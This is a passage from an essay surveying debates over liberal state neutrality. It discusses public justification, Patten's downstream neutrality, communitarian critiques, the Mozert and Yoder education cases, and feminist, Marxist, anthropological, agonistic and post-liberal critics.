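After this criticism, Quong's distinction holds only as a matter of degree. People who share some premises can argue more productively than people who share none, but some disagreements about justice are deeper than some disagreements about the good. Fowler and Stemplowska borrow an example from Joseph Chan, who compares a wise and talented man with a good family and close friends to an addict who sacrifices everything for drugs. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that the first man's life is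 more worthwhile, and people can agree on this without sharing a religion or a philosophy. If shared judgements about justice justify state action, it is hard to see why shared judgements about the good never could.

Quong's position also counts against the idea that one can avoid imposing values by influencing only the procedure. Mike and Sara could agree to settle their dispute by a vote, but Quong denies that this would be enough to make the resulting law legitimate. He holds that the reasons for the law must also appeal to values that all reasonable people can accept, so a fair procedure cannot by itself justify a law that rests on a contested ideal.

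### Does public justification pass its own test?

*A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* extends the criticism to reciprocity, the commitment that underlies Rawls's principle of legitimacy, and argues that reasonable people can disagree about that too. If they can, the principle may fail its own test. Bajaj (2017) describes the critics' argument. Liberals who follow Rawls hold that political power is legitimate only if it is exercised under rules that are justifiable to all reasonable citizens. But many citizens who seem reasonable reject that principle, so it isn't justifiable to all of them and is illegitimate by its own standard. Steven Wall made this argument in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* in 2002.

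Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, had already distinguished self-defeating principles from self-excluding ones, which the charge can conflate. A self-defeating principle implies that it is false, which is a defect. A self-excluding principle only fails its own test for use in political justification. Estlund doesn't count that as a defect in the principle, which may still be true, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the principle to justify political power. Whether a principle excludes itself depends on whose acceptance it requires. Estlund imagines a rule that nobody may use a doctrine to justify political power unless all redheads can accept it. Many redheads would reject the rule, so it would exclude itself. Such a rule passes its own test only if it names a group whose members all agree that they, and nobody else, should have a veto. Estlund calls such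 a group insular.

Liberals can make reasonable people an insular group by defining "reasonable" carefully enough. But other groups might be insular too. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect whose members might all think that only Branch Davidians should have a veto. Their principle would pass its own test just as the liberals' does, so passing the test can't show that the liberals have picked the right group. Estlund concludes that liberals must claim that their principle is true, not only that reasonable people accept it. He thinks they can otherwise leave the truth of moral and religious doctrines out of political justification.

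Raz had earlier criticized Rawls's "epistemic abstinence", his refusal to claim that his theory of justice is true. Raz thought Rawls could not consistently recommend the theory while refusing to make that claim, since to recommend it as the right theory for a society is to say that it is right. *A Defense of Truth-Abstinence in Political Liberalism* defends Rawls against both Raz and Estlund. Edenberg also favours abstinence, and separates the question of what people should believe when others disagree from the question of how a society should manage the disagreement. This distinction gives a government good reason not to tell citizens how confident to be in their religion. It does less to answer Raz, who asked what philosophers commit themselves to when they defend a principle.

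Wall also posed a dilemma for liberals who allow citizens to support the same law for different reasons. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* sets out the dilemma, which arises when citizens disagree about whether a law is justifiable to everyone. If a law binds people only when they all consider it justified, very few laws would be binding, and the theory comes close to anarchism. If the state may enforce the law anyway, it coerces people based on a judgement they dispute, which seems inconsistent with the theory. The paper defends enforcement, arguing that the state should follow the correct view of public justification even when some citizens disagree. Like Estlund's argument, this saves public justification by treating a contested judgement as correct.

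### Patten's "downstream" neutrality

Patten derives neutrality from other values and doesn't look for a neutral foundation for it. Critics such as Nagel assume that neutrality is supposed to come before all other values, and then show that the starting point wasn't neutral. Patten suggests that the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. It would still be neutral in the dispute, although its reason is partial to Sweden. Similarly, he thinks the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good because people should have a fair opportunity for self-determination. By this he means an opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, whether or not it is the best one. One of his reasons is that even valuable activities seldom improve people's lives unless they care about them.

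He illustrates unfairness with a local authority that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for other pastimes. Anyone may take up lacrosse, so nobody is excluded. But residents with no interest in it have to pay for other people's enjoyment with money they could have spent on their own. A special tax on lacrosse would also be unfair, even if it funded schools, because only lacrosse enthusiasts would pay it.

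Perfectionists care more about activities that are especially noble or degrading, and lacrosse is neither. In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher argued that trying to promote the good is "no less legitimate for governments than for private individuals". A perfectionist can add that if the state persuades people to adopt a better way of life, they gain from the change and have no complaint. Patten replies that no policy is likely to persuade everyone. The people who don't change still pay the taxes or penalties, and as others leave their way of life, it becomes more expensive and its institutions weaken. If the state was right about what is good, these people were already living less well than others, and the policy makes them even worse off. Sher was more hopeful that incentives would work, but even a policy that succeeds with most people can leave the rest with this complaint.

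Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, imagines a state that subsidizes opera with a windfall, so that nobody has to pay for it. Patten argues that people who prefer musicals could still lose, because musicals may become more expensive or worse if some of their audience moves to opera. He accepts that a modest subsidy would be defensible if it saved opera from vanishing, but he thinks it would still be somewhat unfair, and that the state has to weigh this unfairness against the benefit.

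Other reasons can therefore outweigh neutrality, but less easily where religion, sexuality, family or culture is at stake, because people lose more when they can't act on these commitments. A state that isn't neutral on these matters may also be telling them that they are less than full members of society, as Patten thinks it does when it denies marriage to same-sex couples. The state has no reason at all to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Patten thinks anyone who demanded neutrality towards such a conception would contradict themselves, because they would be claiming a fair opportunity that they were trying to deny to others.

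This account concedes to the critics that neutrality rests on a value that is not itself neutral, and that the state may sometimes promote a way of life because it is good. But Patten still limits how the state may do so, even when its judgement about the good is correct. A government that wants to favour one way of life must have an important aim that it can't achieve by fairer means, and must consider the burden on people who will not change.

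Someone who cares about self-determination can accept that limit without believing that the case for neutrality is itself neutral. Mill's Calvinist can't accept it, and Patten's charge of contradiction doesn't apply to him, because he can demand that the state obey God without claiming any right to self-determination. To answer him, Patten would have to argue that self-determination is worth protecting, as Mill argued that autonomy is.

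## Do communitarians show that the neutral framework is itself a way of life?

Mill's Calvinist rejects the value behind neutrality. In the 1980s several philosophers complained more broadly that a framework of neutral rights carries a particular picture of what people are and how they should reason. Commentators called these philosophers communitarians because they held that people get their identities and values from communities and that politics cannot set this aside. The best known were Michael Sandel, Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor. Sandel considers the label misleading, since it suggests that people's rights should depend on whatever values prevail in their community. He claims instead that nobody can work out which rights people have without some view of what is good.

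Communitarian arguments often combine claims about persons, justification and social effects, and these need different replies. Rawls could be wrong about what a person is, for example, and still have defended the right principles. A framework that nobody can justify to outsiders might still be good for the people who live under it.

### Sandel on the self and its ends

Sandel's argument starts from Rawls's claim in *A Theory of Justice* that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Rawls therefore had the people in the original position choose principles before they know their own ends.

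Sandel calls a person understood in this way an unencumbered self. He objects that people often recognize obligations they never chose, such as duties to God or to their own people. If they saw themselves as Rawls described them, they would have to reinterpret these obligations as choices or dismiss them as confusions. A state that regards its citizens as unencumbered selves therefore takes a position on what their commitments are. In a 1997 lecture, Sandel gives the example of Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote in 1985 that religious beliefs worthy of respect are "the product of free and voluntary choice", although a believer who feels commanded by God would not describe faith that way.

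Sandel also argued that this picture of the person is too thin for Rawls's own purposes. Rawls's difference principle treats the distribution of natural talents as a common asset. A review of Sandel's first book in Partisan Review (1984) explains that talents come attached to individuals, so the parties to Rawls's contract need some reason to think they are entitled to share them out. People who already saw themselves as members of one community might have such a reason, but it is less clear that independent choosers would.

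Will Kymlicka thinks Sandel is attacking a claim that liberals don't need, namely that the self exists before all its ends. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he argued that liberals need only believe that people can re-examine any particular end while relying on their other ends. A woman wondering whether to leave her church might judge it by her loyalty to her family, and at another time judge her family by what the church taught her. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes Kymlicka's view that "our essential interest is leading a good life". Since people can be mistaken about what a good life is, they have an interest in being able to revise their ideas about it.

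Kymlicka's reply is a good answer to the claim about persons. Sandel accepts that people's identities can change as they reflect on them, so he and Kymlicka may not differ much about psychology. But the reply still gives special importance to the ability to revise one's ends. A nun who has taken vows for life may agree that she could break them, yet regard that ability as a temptation rather than an interest the state should protect.

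Rawls replied that he assumed nothing about the metaphysics of the self. His later theory describes people only as citizens, whom he called "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims carry political weight because they make them, provided the claims are not unjust. Sandel answers that a divine command then counts, for political purposes, as just another thing that somebody wants. Believers may think of the command differently in private, but they have to accept this description in public.

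Sandel also doubts that political values such as toleration always outweigh religious ones. If the Catholic Church is right that a fetus has the moral status of a child, toleration and women's equality may not be strong enough reasons to let each woman decide whether to have an abortion. Sandel thinks women should have the right to decide, but that defenders of this right must argue that the Church is wrong about the fetus. So Rawls's reply removes the claim about persons from the dispute but doesn't settle the claim about justification.

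Amy Gutmann made a more practical objection in *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism* (1985). She thought communitarians presented a false choice between seeing people as formed by their communities and seeing them as independent of those communities. Someone whose community has shaped them deeply can still have good reason to want rights against it. Her example was seventeenth-century Salem, where Puritans with the kind of shared purpose communitarians admire hanged people as witches. Sandel can reply that he never wanted local majorities to decide what rights people have, but he then has to explain which shared purposes a government may promote, and how.

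### Does the procedural republic undermine itself?

Sandel's answer draws on an older, republican idea of freedom. According to this tradition, people are free when they share in governing themselves, which requires some knowledge of public affairs and a sense of belonging to the community whose future is at stake. Citizens don't acquire these qualities automatically, so the state has to help form them, a task Sandel calls the formative project. A state that is neutral about its citizens' character cannot pursue this project. He therefore argues that a "procedural republic" that puts fair procedures before ends gradually loses the civic habits that self-government depends on.

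Much of Sandel's evidence comes from changes in how American officials justified their policies. Louis Brandeis, a reformer who later joined the Supreme Court, wanted to break up monopolies so that citizens could control economic power. He even favoured letting Gillette fix the retail price of its razors, so that small druggists could survive competition from chain stores. Thurman Arnold, who took over the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1938, brought more cases than the department had in its previous history, but he wanted to lower consumer prices. Sandel sees the same shift between *Gobitis*, where Frankfurter defended the flag salute as a way to form citizens, and *Barnette*, where Jackson held that the government could not override individual rights for that purpose.

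These examples show that the reasons behind American policy changed, but they show much less about whether the change weakened civic habits. In a 1996 lecture, Sandel observed that the triumph of the new idea of freedom coincided with Americans' growing sense of disempowerment, but that could have many explanations. His own history suggests that the national economy could be one. Reformers in the early twentieth century already feared that it had overpowered local democracy, decades before he thinks neutrality became dominant.

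Peddle (1997), in *Liberalism, Republicanism And The Spirit Of American Politics*, argues that this history is one-sided because it neglects the civic side of the New Deal, which helped draw Black Americans into national politics. If so, during the years when Sandel thinks the civic ideal was fading, participation was growing among people whom the earlier republic had excluded.

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet complained that both Sandel's targets and his remedies are unclear. The complaint seems fair. Sandel criticizes Rawls's theory, the Supreme Court and economic policies that neither of them devised. As for remedies, Peddle reports that he wants to disperse power to local communities, while The New York Review of Books describes his interest in "soulcraft", the design of institutions to cultivate virtue. Neither proposal settles what should happen when a town's idea of virtue includes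 compulsory prayer. Rawls allowed the state to encourage tolerance and a sense of fairness, so long as it did so to support a just constitution and not as a complete ideal of life. He and Sandel therefore disagree partly about how much civic virtue a free society needs, a question that historical comparisons might help to answer.

### MacIntyre on liberal standards of argument

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that people cannot assess reasons without standards for what counts as a good reason, and that they inherit those standards from traditions of enquiry. A follower of Thomas Aquinas and a follower of David Hume disagree about justice partly because they disagree about how to reason about it. Liberals hoped to avoid this problem by finding principles that any rational person would accept. MacIntyre thought they had failed, because they never agreed on what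 those principles were. In his view, their continuing debate had turned liberalism into one more tradition, with its own texts and rules of argument.

One of those rules concerns what people may say about the good. On MacIntyre's account, people in a liberal society may hold any view of the good life, but in public, officials treat that view as one preference to weigh against others. An Aristotelian who thinks that politics exists to discover and pursue the human good can take part only by presenting this aim as a personal preference. She can vote and speak, but under a procedure that already excludes her view of what the discussion is for.

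If MacIntyre is right, liberals can't claim to stand outside all traditions. It doesn't follow that their conclusions are mistaken or that all traditions are equally good, and MacIntyre himself rejected that inference. He thought a tradition could run into problems it couldn't solve by its own standards, and that its members might then see that a rival tradition explained the failure better. A liberal could accept this account and argue that it describes Europe's wars of religion, in which Christians who had tried to enforce one faith eventually learned to value toleration.

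Another response is to accept that liberalism is local and not treat this as a problem. The philosopher Richard Rorty, whom Sandel quotes, welcomed Rawls's later work as an attempt to organize the intuitions of American liberals without giving them a philosophical foundation. Rawls did not go that far, and Sandel explains the risk of doing so. American ideas of citizenship in 1858 arguably accommodated slavery, so anyone appealing only to those ideas would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right to oppose it.

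### Taylor on Quebec and the "fighting creed"

In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Taylor starts from a dispute over Quebec's language laws. These laws stopped French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any language other than French. Many English-speaking Canadians objected that the laws restricted individual rights and discriminated between citizens. Taylor connects their objection to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's model of liberalism, which bases neutrality on equal respect.

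Dworkin's model would let officials treat French as a resource, like clean air, and keep it available for anyone who wants to use it. But Taylor points out that Quebec's governments also wanted to ensure that future generations would want to use it. Their policies "actively seek to create members of the community". A state cannot adopt that aim and remain neutral between people who want to preserve their ancestors' culture and people who want to leave it. Taylor prefers a liberalism in which the state always protects fundamental rights, such as free speech and due process, but may restrict lesser freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, if it has a strong reason.

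Taylor shows that neutral rules can frustrate an aim that a liberal society might reasonably have. But a policy that tries to give future generations a particular loyalty shapes people who have no say in it, so it faces the complaints about imposing values that neutrality was meant to answer. Kymlicka would support some protection for minority cultures, because people need a culture to make their choices in. But according to *The Problem with Liberalism*, he thinks liberals can endorse minority rights only as far as those rights respect individuals' freedom or autonomy. That would seem to allow Quebec to keep French available but give it less power over whether people's grandchildren choose to speak it.

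Taylor also argues that no form of liberalism, including his own, can be neutral ground for all cultures. People who hope for neutral ground usually assume that citizens can separate politics from religion and keep their deepest disagreements out of public life. Taylor thinks the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* refutes them, because mainstream Islam does not accept that separation, and many Muslims see Western liberalism as an outgrowth of Christianity. This is too sweeping, since Muslims disagree among themselves about the separation. But his argument requires only that some people reject it on principle, and some clearly do.

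Taylor concludes that liberalism is "a fighting creed", but he doesn't see this as a reason to abandon it. A state that protects a novelist from people who want to kill him has taken a side, and he thinks it should. His argument undermines the claim that liberals impose nothing, but they can still argue that some of what they impose is justified.

### Does exposure to other views impose a value?

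It is harder to say whether a reading lesson imposes anything. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court considered a complaint by fundamentalist Christian families in Tennessee. The dispute began when Vicki Frost read "A Visit to Mars", a story in her daughter's textbook that she thought endorsed telepathy. *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* (Stolzenberg, 1993) reports that Frost also found the witches' chant from *Macbeth* and pictures of women in nontraditional roles. The parents objected to a passage in which Anne Frank urges a friend to find "some religion" but does not insist on a particular one.

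Some schools let the children use other books during reading lessons. Six weeks later the school board voted to make the series compulsory and to suspend children who refused. Seven families sued to have their own children excused from those lessons. They didn't ask the schools to stop using the books. Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in their edited text of the case that the trial court awarded the families $51,531 and ordered the schools to stop requiring the children to read the series. The appeals court unanimously reversed that decision.

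Chief Judge Pierce Lively distinguished exposing children to ideas from compelling them to affirm a belief. Schools had compelled affirmation in the flag-salute cases, whereas Hawkins County only made children read and discuss stories. He also distinguished civil tolerance from religious tolerance. Schools may teach children to live peacefully with people of other faiths, but they may not teach that all faiths are equally good, and he found no evidence that Hawkins County had taught this.

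Judge Danny Boggs agreed with the result but not with the claim that reading was mere exposure. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church had an index of forbidden books, and reading them was a mortal sin. A school that made a Catholic child read one would have compelled an act that the child's religion prohibited. Boggs saw no important difference between that case and the case of the Tennessee parents, who believed that studying the whole series was wrong.

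According to Stolzenberg, the parents also objected to diversity itself. The county's superintendent said that the textbooks exposed pupils to various values without promoting any. But a child who meets many religions side by side may keep her parents' faith and still come to see it as one opinion among several. Stolzenberg distinguishes a faith "that is innocent of alternatives" from one that is not.

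On that understanding, the school board did impose a value. It used the threat of suspension to make children practise comparing views and reaching their own conclusions, a practice their parents thought harmful. In a separate opinion, Judge Cornelia Kennedy defended this as preparation for self-government. She acknowledged that pupils would have to form their own judgements on questions their parents believed the Bible had settled. The lessons were a version of Sandel's formative project, carried out by a school system that described them as neutral. This suggests that the procedural republic had not given up forming citizens as completely as he thought.

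It is unclear how much the lessons changed the children. Stolzenberg discusses research suggesting that schools have little effect on pupils' political values. People with more schooling tend to be more attached to democratic values, but they may have differed from other people to begin with. She assumes that schools have some influence, though not enough to overwhelm a family's.

Excusing the children would also have shaped them, because they would have grown up without learning about other ways of life. They had not chosen that or the textbooks. The parents could reasonably complain that the board was imposing on them, but no policy would have left the children's values untouched. The board could still have imposed less. Boggs noted that nobody had testified to actual problems when schools let the children use other books, although the board argued that a lasting exemption would force teachers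 to change their lessons for everyone.

### Why the Amish won and the Tennessee parents lost

Fifteen years earlier, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court had sided with Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until age sixteen. The Court held that high school would interfere substantially with the children's religious development by surrounding them with worldly values and taking them away from their community at a formative age, even though no one would make them renounce their faith or perform a forbidden act. The Court therefore recognized the kind of harm that the *Mozert* parents later described.

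Lively thought the cases differed because the Amish wanted to stay apart from modern society, while the Tennessee parents wanted their children to learn the skills for living in it. Tennessee also allowed parents to use church schools or teach at home. But Boggs pointed out that even modest private tuition roughly doubled the average resident's state and local tax burden. It is also odd to give the Tennessee families a weaker claim because they asked for less. They wanted their children to stay in school and miss one set of lessons, whereas the Amish wanted to leave school altogether.

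The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) weakened some of Lively's reasoning. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted to withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Court ruled 6–3 that they were entitled to a preliminary order allowing this while their case continued. It said the test from *Yoder* is whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development, so whether the lesson counts as "exposure" does not settle the matter. It also rejected the argument that dissatisfied parents could pay for private school.

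*Mahmoud* doesn't show that *Mozert* would be decided differently today. The Court thought the Maryland books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, and it noted that the board had encouraged teachers to correct children who disagreed. The dissenters thought the lessons mainly taught children that gay and transgender people exist and deserve kindness. The Court told judges to consider whether schools present material neutrally and how old the pupils are. A judge who applied this test to the Tennessee textbooks in *Mozert* would still have to decide whether a neutral presentation of many views can interfere with a faith.

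It is not easy to say whose values count in any of these cases. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, objected that the Court had not found out what most of the children wanted. Someone who worries about imposing values on people who have no say should share that concern. But a fourteen-year-old's answer would depend on what the child had already been allowed to learn.

### Autonomy or diversity?

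In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), the political theorist William Galston describes what divides liberals over such cases. Some value autonomy and want people to examine their lives and direct them for themselves. Others value diversity and want groups with different ways of life to tolerate one another, even if some of those groups discourage self-examination. These aims often support each other, since people who choose for themselves tend to live in different ways. They conflict when a community can preserve its way of life only by limiting what its children learn.

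A liberal who puts autonomy first can defend the Hawkins County board, and perhaps Wisconsin too, by arguing that children should know enough about other lives to choose among them. But this liberal can't claim to be neutral towards parents who think a child is better off without that choice. Galston favoured diversity, which gives more weight to the parents' side. His position imposes less on dissenting communities, but it leaves their children more firmly under values the children had no say in. It also requires everyone to accept civil tolerance. The Tennessee parents accepted this, but a group that wanted to suppress other religions would not.

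Gutmann doubted that the two kinds of liberalism differ much in the classroom. In *Civic Education and Social Diversity* (1995), she argued that children need largely the same skills and virtues to be citizens as to direct their own lives. Children who learn to weigh arguments and take opponents seriously will probably also learn to look at their parents' beliefs from outside. A state could reduce this effect by excusing some children from some lessons, but it could not excuse everyone and still have citizens able to take part in fair deliberation.

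*Mozert* therefore supports a limited version of the communitarian claim. The liberal framework favours people who can hold their beliefs while knowing that others reasonably reject them. For the Tennessee parents, protecting their children from that attitude was part of living by their faith. But the framework isn't a complete way of life, since Amish farmers, Catholic nuns and atheist novelists can all live under it.

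## What do critics from other traditions add?

The parents in *Mozert* objected to a neutral rule because they rejected the attitude to belief that the rule favoured. Critics from other traditions argue that neutral rules can be one-sided even among people who share most liberal values. Their examples include working hours, news reports and school dress codes. Some of these critics want to repair the rules, others want to keep them permanently open to challenge, and a few would rather have a state that openly promotes what it considers good.

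### Men's lives as the standard

In *Difference and Dominance*, the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues that American sex discrimination law measures women against men. Courts ask whether an employer treats a woman differently from a man in the same situation. But MacKinnon observes that employers design most jobs for someone who is not the main carer of a small child. An employer who expects this of everyone treats the sexes alike, but excludes far more women than men where mothers do most of the childcare. A woman who objects seems to be asking the court for special treatment. MacKinnon answers that employers first took gender into account on "the day the job was structured with that expectation".

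When the town divided its money between two faiths, each faith could argue for the baseline that suited it. In MacKinnon's example, employers and judges don't notice that there is a baseline, so nobody has to argue for it. Pregnancy makes the baseline easier to see. Under the legal reasoning she criticizes, giving pregnant workers a benefit is discriminatory because only women need it, but withholding it is not discriminatory, because only women go without it. In an essay reposted by Red Sails, MacKinnon describes how Lillian Garland helped change this. Garland's employer, a savings and loan association, refused to reinstate her after pregnancy leave, and her case established that a law guaranteeing such leave does not discriminate by sex.

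MacKinnon credits neutral rules with getting some women into universities, professions and the military. She thinks they work best for women whose careers already look like men's. But they can hurt mothers in custody disputes, since a judge who compares the parents' incomes will often prefer the father.

The New Republic's *In Harm's Way* defends gender-blind law in a discussion of sexual harassment. It argues that because men and women on average perceive the same situations differently, equal citizenship requires a legal standard that does not treat those differences as decisive. That is a good reason to have one standard for everybody, but it doesn't settle what the standard should be. For example, an employer could offer shorter hours to any parent of a small child. The policy would be gender-blind, and the employer would no longer be assuming that workers have someone else at home.

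Repairs of this kind would answer much of MacKinnon's complaint, but she wants judges to go further and ask whether a rule helps to keep women subordinate to men. She models this on how courts handled race in the 1960s. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage applied equally to Black and white people, but in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) the Supreme Court recognized it as a measure to maintain white supremacy. MacKinnon doesn't claim that her test is neutral. People who think mothers should stay at home would lose under it, and she thinks they should lose.

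### Fish on neutral principles

Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who also taught law, doubts that lawyers should look for neutral principles. *When Principles Get In The Way* (Fish, 1996) describes how the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler tried to justify *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision against segregated schools. Wechsler wanted a principle that a judge would apply in the same way whoever stood to gain. The best he could find was freedom of association, but segregation denies association to people who want it and integration forces it on people who don't, so the principle seemed to support both sides.

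Fish says the two wishes look equal only because Wechsler left out the history of racism that gave them their meaning. He thinks opponents of affirmative action do the same when they call it "reverse racism", and that appealing to principle lets them refuse a remedy while sounding high-minded. In *Theory Minimalism* (2000) he extends the argument to words such as "fairness" and "equality". Equality could mean that everyone may apply for a place, or that a college should allow for what applicants have been through. The word alone doesn't determine which meaning applies, and choosing one brings in the substantive views that the principle was supposed to avoid.

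The best reply comes from Ronald Dworkin, in a passage that Fish quotes. Dworkin urged lawyers not to adopt one theory of free speech when they worry about pornography and another when they worry about flag burning. Even if a principle needs contested content before people can use it, it can still constrain them in later cases. For example, a judge who protects flag burners because offense is not the same as harm will have to explain why that reasoning doesn't protect a pornographer.

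Fish would rather people asked whether a policy works. But segregation in the South did work if the aim was to keep Black children out of white schools, so someone still has to defend the aim. Fish accepts that his argument can't do this. He also concedes that his slogan that neutral principles do not exist is "too sweeping", and that his criticism gives no guidance on what to do.

### Equal time for unequal sides

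The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought that equal treatment protects those who already have an advantage. In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), he imagines a magazine that prints a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI side by side. He expects the favourable one to win because most readers already have a good opinion of the FBI.

This could happen even if the reports are fair. If a reader thinks the FBI is four times as likely to be honest as corrupt, and the two reports are equally strong evidence, they cancel out and the odds stay at four to one. To bring the reader to even odds, the editor would have to print evidence against the FBI four times as strong as the evidence for it. That would correct a bias if the reader's trust was unfounded, but it would create one if the reader had good reason for it. Marcuse was sure the trust was unfounded because he believed that monopolistic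 media had shaped people's opinions before any debate began, but he does little to demonstrate this.

In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse added that the Left could not afford equal access to the mass media. A government could remedy that by giving poorer groups airtime or money, without judging whether they were right. (Iris Young and Lynn Sanders later raised a related worry about whose way of speaking gets a hearing.) But Marcuse went much further and proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from movements that promote aggression, armament or racial and religious discrimination, and from those that oppose extending public services, social security or medical care. Someone who campaigned against a new health programme could lose the right to hold a meeting.

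Marcuse wanted the decision made by everyone who had learned to think rationally and independently, which in an indoctrinated society would be "a small number indeed". He admitted in the postscript that the proposal presupposes the goal it is meant to achieve. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that he treats the majority as objects of benevolent concern, with no voice of their own. This objection is stronger against his remedy than against his diagnosis, because someone can believe that money distorts public debate and still want the people who have been misled to decide what to do about it.

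### Who decides what counts as religion?

Officials who want to treat religions alike first have to decide what is religious. In *French Secularism and the "Islamic Veil Affair"*, the anthropologist Talal Asad (2006) examines the commission whose report led France to ban headscarves from public schools in 2004. The commission recommended forbidding "conspicuous" religious signs, such as headscarves, kippas and large crosses, but allowing "discreet" ones, including small crosses, stars of David and miniature Qur'ans.

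The rule formally treated every religion alike, banning large signs and allowing small ones. Asad points out that a girl who covers her hair because she thinks God requires it is not wearing a sign, and nobody believes that God requires her to carry a miniature Qur'an instead. Muslims disagree about whether the headscarf is a duty, so the commission had to choose an interpretation before it could apply its rule. It chose to treat the headscarf as a symbol of Islam.

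The commission also tried to distinguish girls who wanted to wear the headscarf from girls whose families pressured them to. According to Asad, it did not consider whether any bareheaded girls secretly wanted to wear one. Patrick Weil, a commission member, said that it had to choose between two groups' freedom and that it sided with the large majority of Muslim girls, who did not want the headscarf. Protecting these girls from pressure may be a good reason for the law, but to act on it, officials had to decide what the headscarf meant and whose wishes to investigate.

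Saba Mahmood, also an anthropologist, argues in *Religious Difference in a Secular Age* (2016) that secular government in Egypt has hardened the divisions it was supposed to manage. When Egyptians drafted their constitution in 1923, some proposed giving religious minorities a proportionate share of representatives. Without that share, Christians would depend on the goodwill of a Muslim majority, but guaranteeing it would make religion a permanent part of a political system that was supposed to ignore religion. The drafters rejected the idea, and Egyptians had much the same argument in 2012. Today the state lets Christians and Jews follow their own family law, but it does not recognize the Bahá'ís, who may hold their beliefs only in private.

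The sociologist Christian Joppke (2017), in *Blaming Secularism*, grants part of this. Any state that protects religious liberty must decide which claims are religious, so it can't be completely neutral about religion. He also accepts that the European Court of Human Rights has applied a double standard. It allowed crucifixes in Italian classrooms as a "passive symbol", although it had earlier described the Islamic veil as a "powerful external symbol".

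But Joppke thinks Egypt's minorities suffer from too little secularism. The constitution makes the principles of sharia the main source of legislation. A court upheld officials' refusal to record conversions from Islam to Christianity by arguing that God sent the religions in chronological order, so nobody can convert to an older one. No secular principle requires such a ruling. Joppke would give all Egyptians the same secular family law. Mahmood agrees that a more secular state would improve the minorities' lives, and she says she is not calling for an end to secularism. Her argument that secularism causes religious conflict is therefore weaker than the argument she shares with Asad, that a secular state has to take positions on religion to govern it.

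### Mouffe on consensus and exclusion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would let believers bring their convictions into national politics if they translate them into language that non-believers can understand. In The Immanent Frame's *A thought-provoking study* (2016), Asad objects that Habermas does not ask non-believers to translate anything in return. Mill's Calvinist would face much the same limit under Habermas as under Rawls. Any consensus the others then reached would depend partly on his leaving God's command out of the discussion.

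The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks every consensus involves some exclusion like this. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she argues that people can follow a procedure only if they already agree, in practice, about how to apply its rules. They learn this from a shared way of life, so a procedure always comes with ethical commitments. Someone also has to end the discussion, which excludes possibilities that others still wanted to pursue. Mouffe objects to presenting that decision as required by reason, because the losers then seem to have no grounds for challenging it, as they could after a political defeat.

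Mouffe's alternative is a politics in which opponents see each other as adversaries rather than enemies. They attack each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, a later statement of Mouffe's view, adds that citizens need a choice between real alternatives. Mouffe predicts that if politicians offer only consensus, people will put their passions into religious, ethnic or nationalist movements instead. That is plausible, but she offers little evidence that consensus politics caused the movements she mentions.

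The main difficulty is that Mouffe excludes people too. She requires adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret these values differently, so the Calvinist may still be excluded. She doesn't explain what would persuade him to respect his opponents, or what they should do if he refuses. She defends the exclusion by arguing that democracies need limits but should admit that these limits are political. This gives him a little more than Quong does, because Mouffe acknowledges that other people decided to exclude him, and the decision may be easier to reopen if everyone acknowledges this.

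### States that say what is good

Several Catholic writers in the United States, often called post-liberals, conclude that if no procedure is neutral, a government might as well be open about what it values. In *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018), Patrick Deneen argued that liberal institutions gradually turn people into the independent individuals that liberal theory describes. He gives the example of the Amish, who forbid insurance because people who can rely on a company have less need of their neighbours. A state that permits insurance forces nobody to buy it, but those who do buy it have less reason to help when a neighbour's barn burns down. As a result, even people who would have preferred the old arrangement lose it.

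This explains how a permissive rule can change people who never chose to change. But the Amish are also the best counterexample to Deneen's argument, because they have kept their rule under a liberal state. They can keep it as long as members who want insurance may leave. At that time Deneen mostly recommended strengthening local communities, which liberals have no reason to oppose. In *Regime Change* (2023), he called for a new elite that would use political power on behalf of ordinary people's values.

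Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, would also have officials direct society towards the common good, and considers "strong rule" for that purpose legitimate. In *Beyond Originalism*, Vermeule (2020) told conservatives to stop insisting that judges follow the Constitution's original meaning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enter Conservative Living Constitutionalism* quotes his call for a candid willingness to "legislate morality". Vermeule thinks law shapes people's desires in any case, and he expects some who first experience a law as coercion to be grateful for it later. Walayat, in *Vermeule’s Society and Its Enemies*, says critics misread Vermeule's position as advice to judges alone, when it is a theory of what a political community is for.

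Some of the sharpest replies to Vermeule have come from other conservatives. The Federalist Society's *Against Living Common Goodism*, by Judge William Pryor, argues that Vermeule's method differs only in name from that of Justice William Brennan, a liberal who also read the Constitution in light of changing moral views. Judges who are allowed to enforce the common good will enforce their own idea of it, and Vermeule can't ensure that future judges will share his Catholic views.

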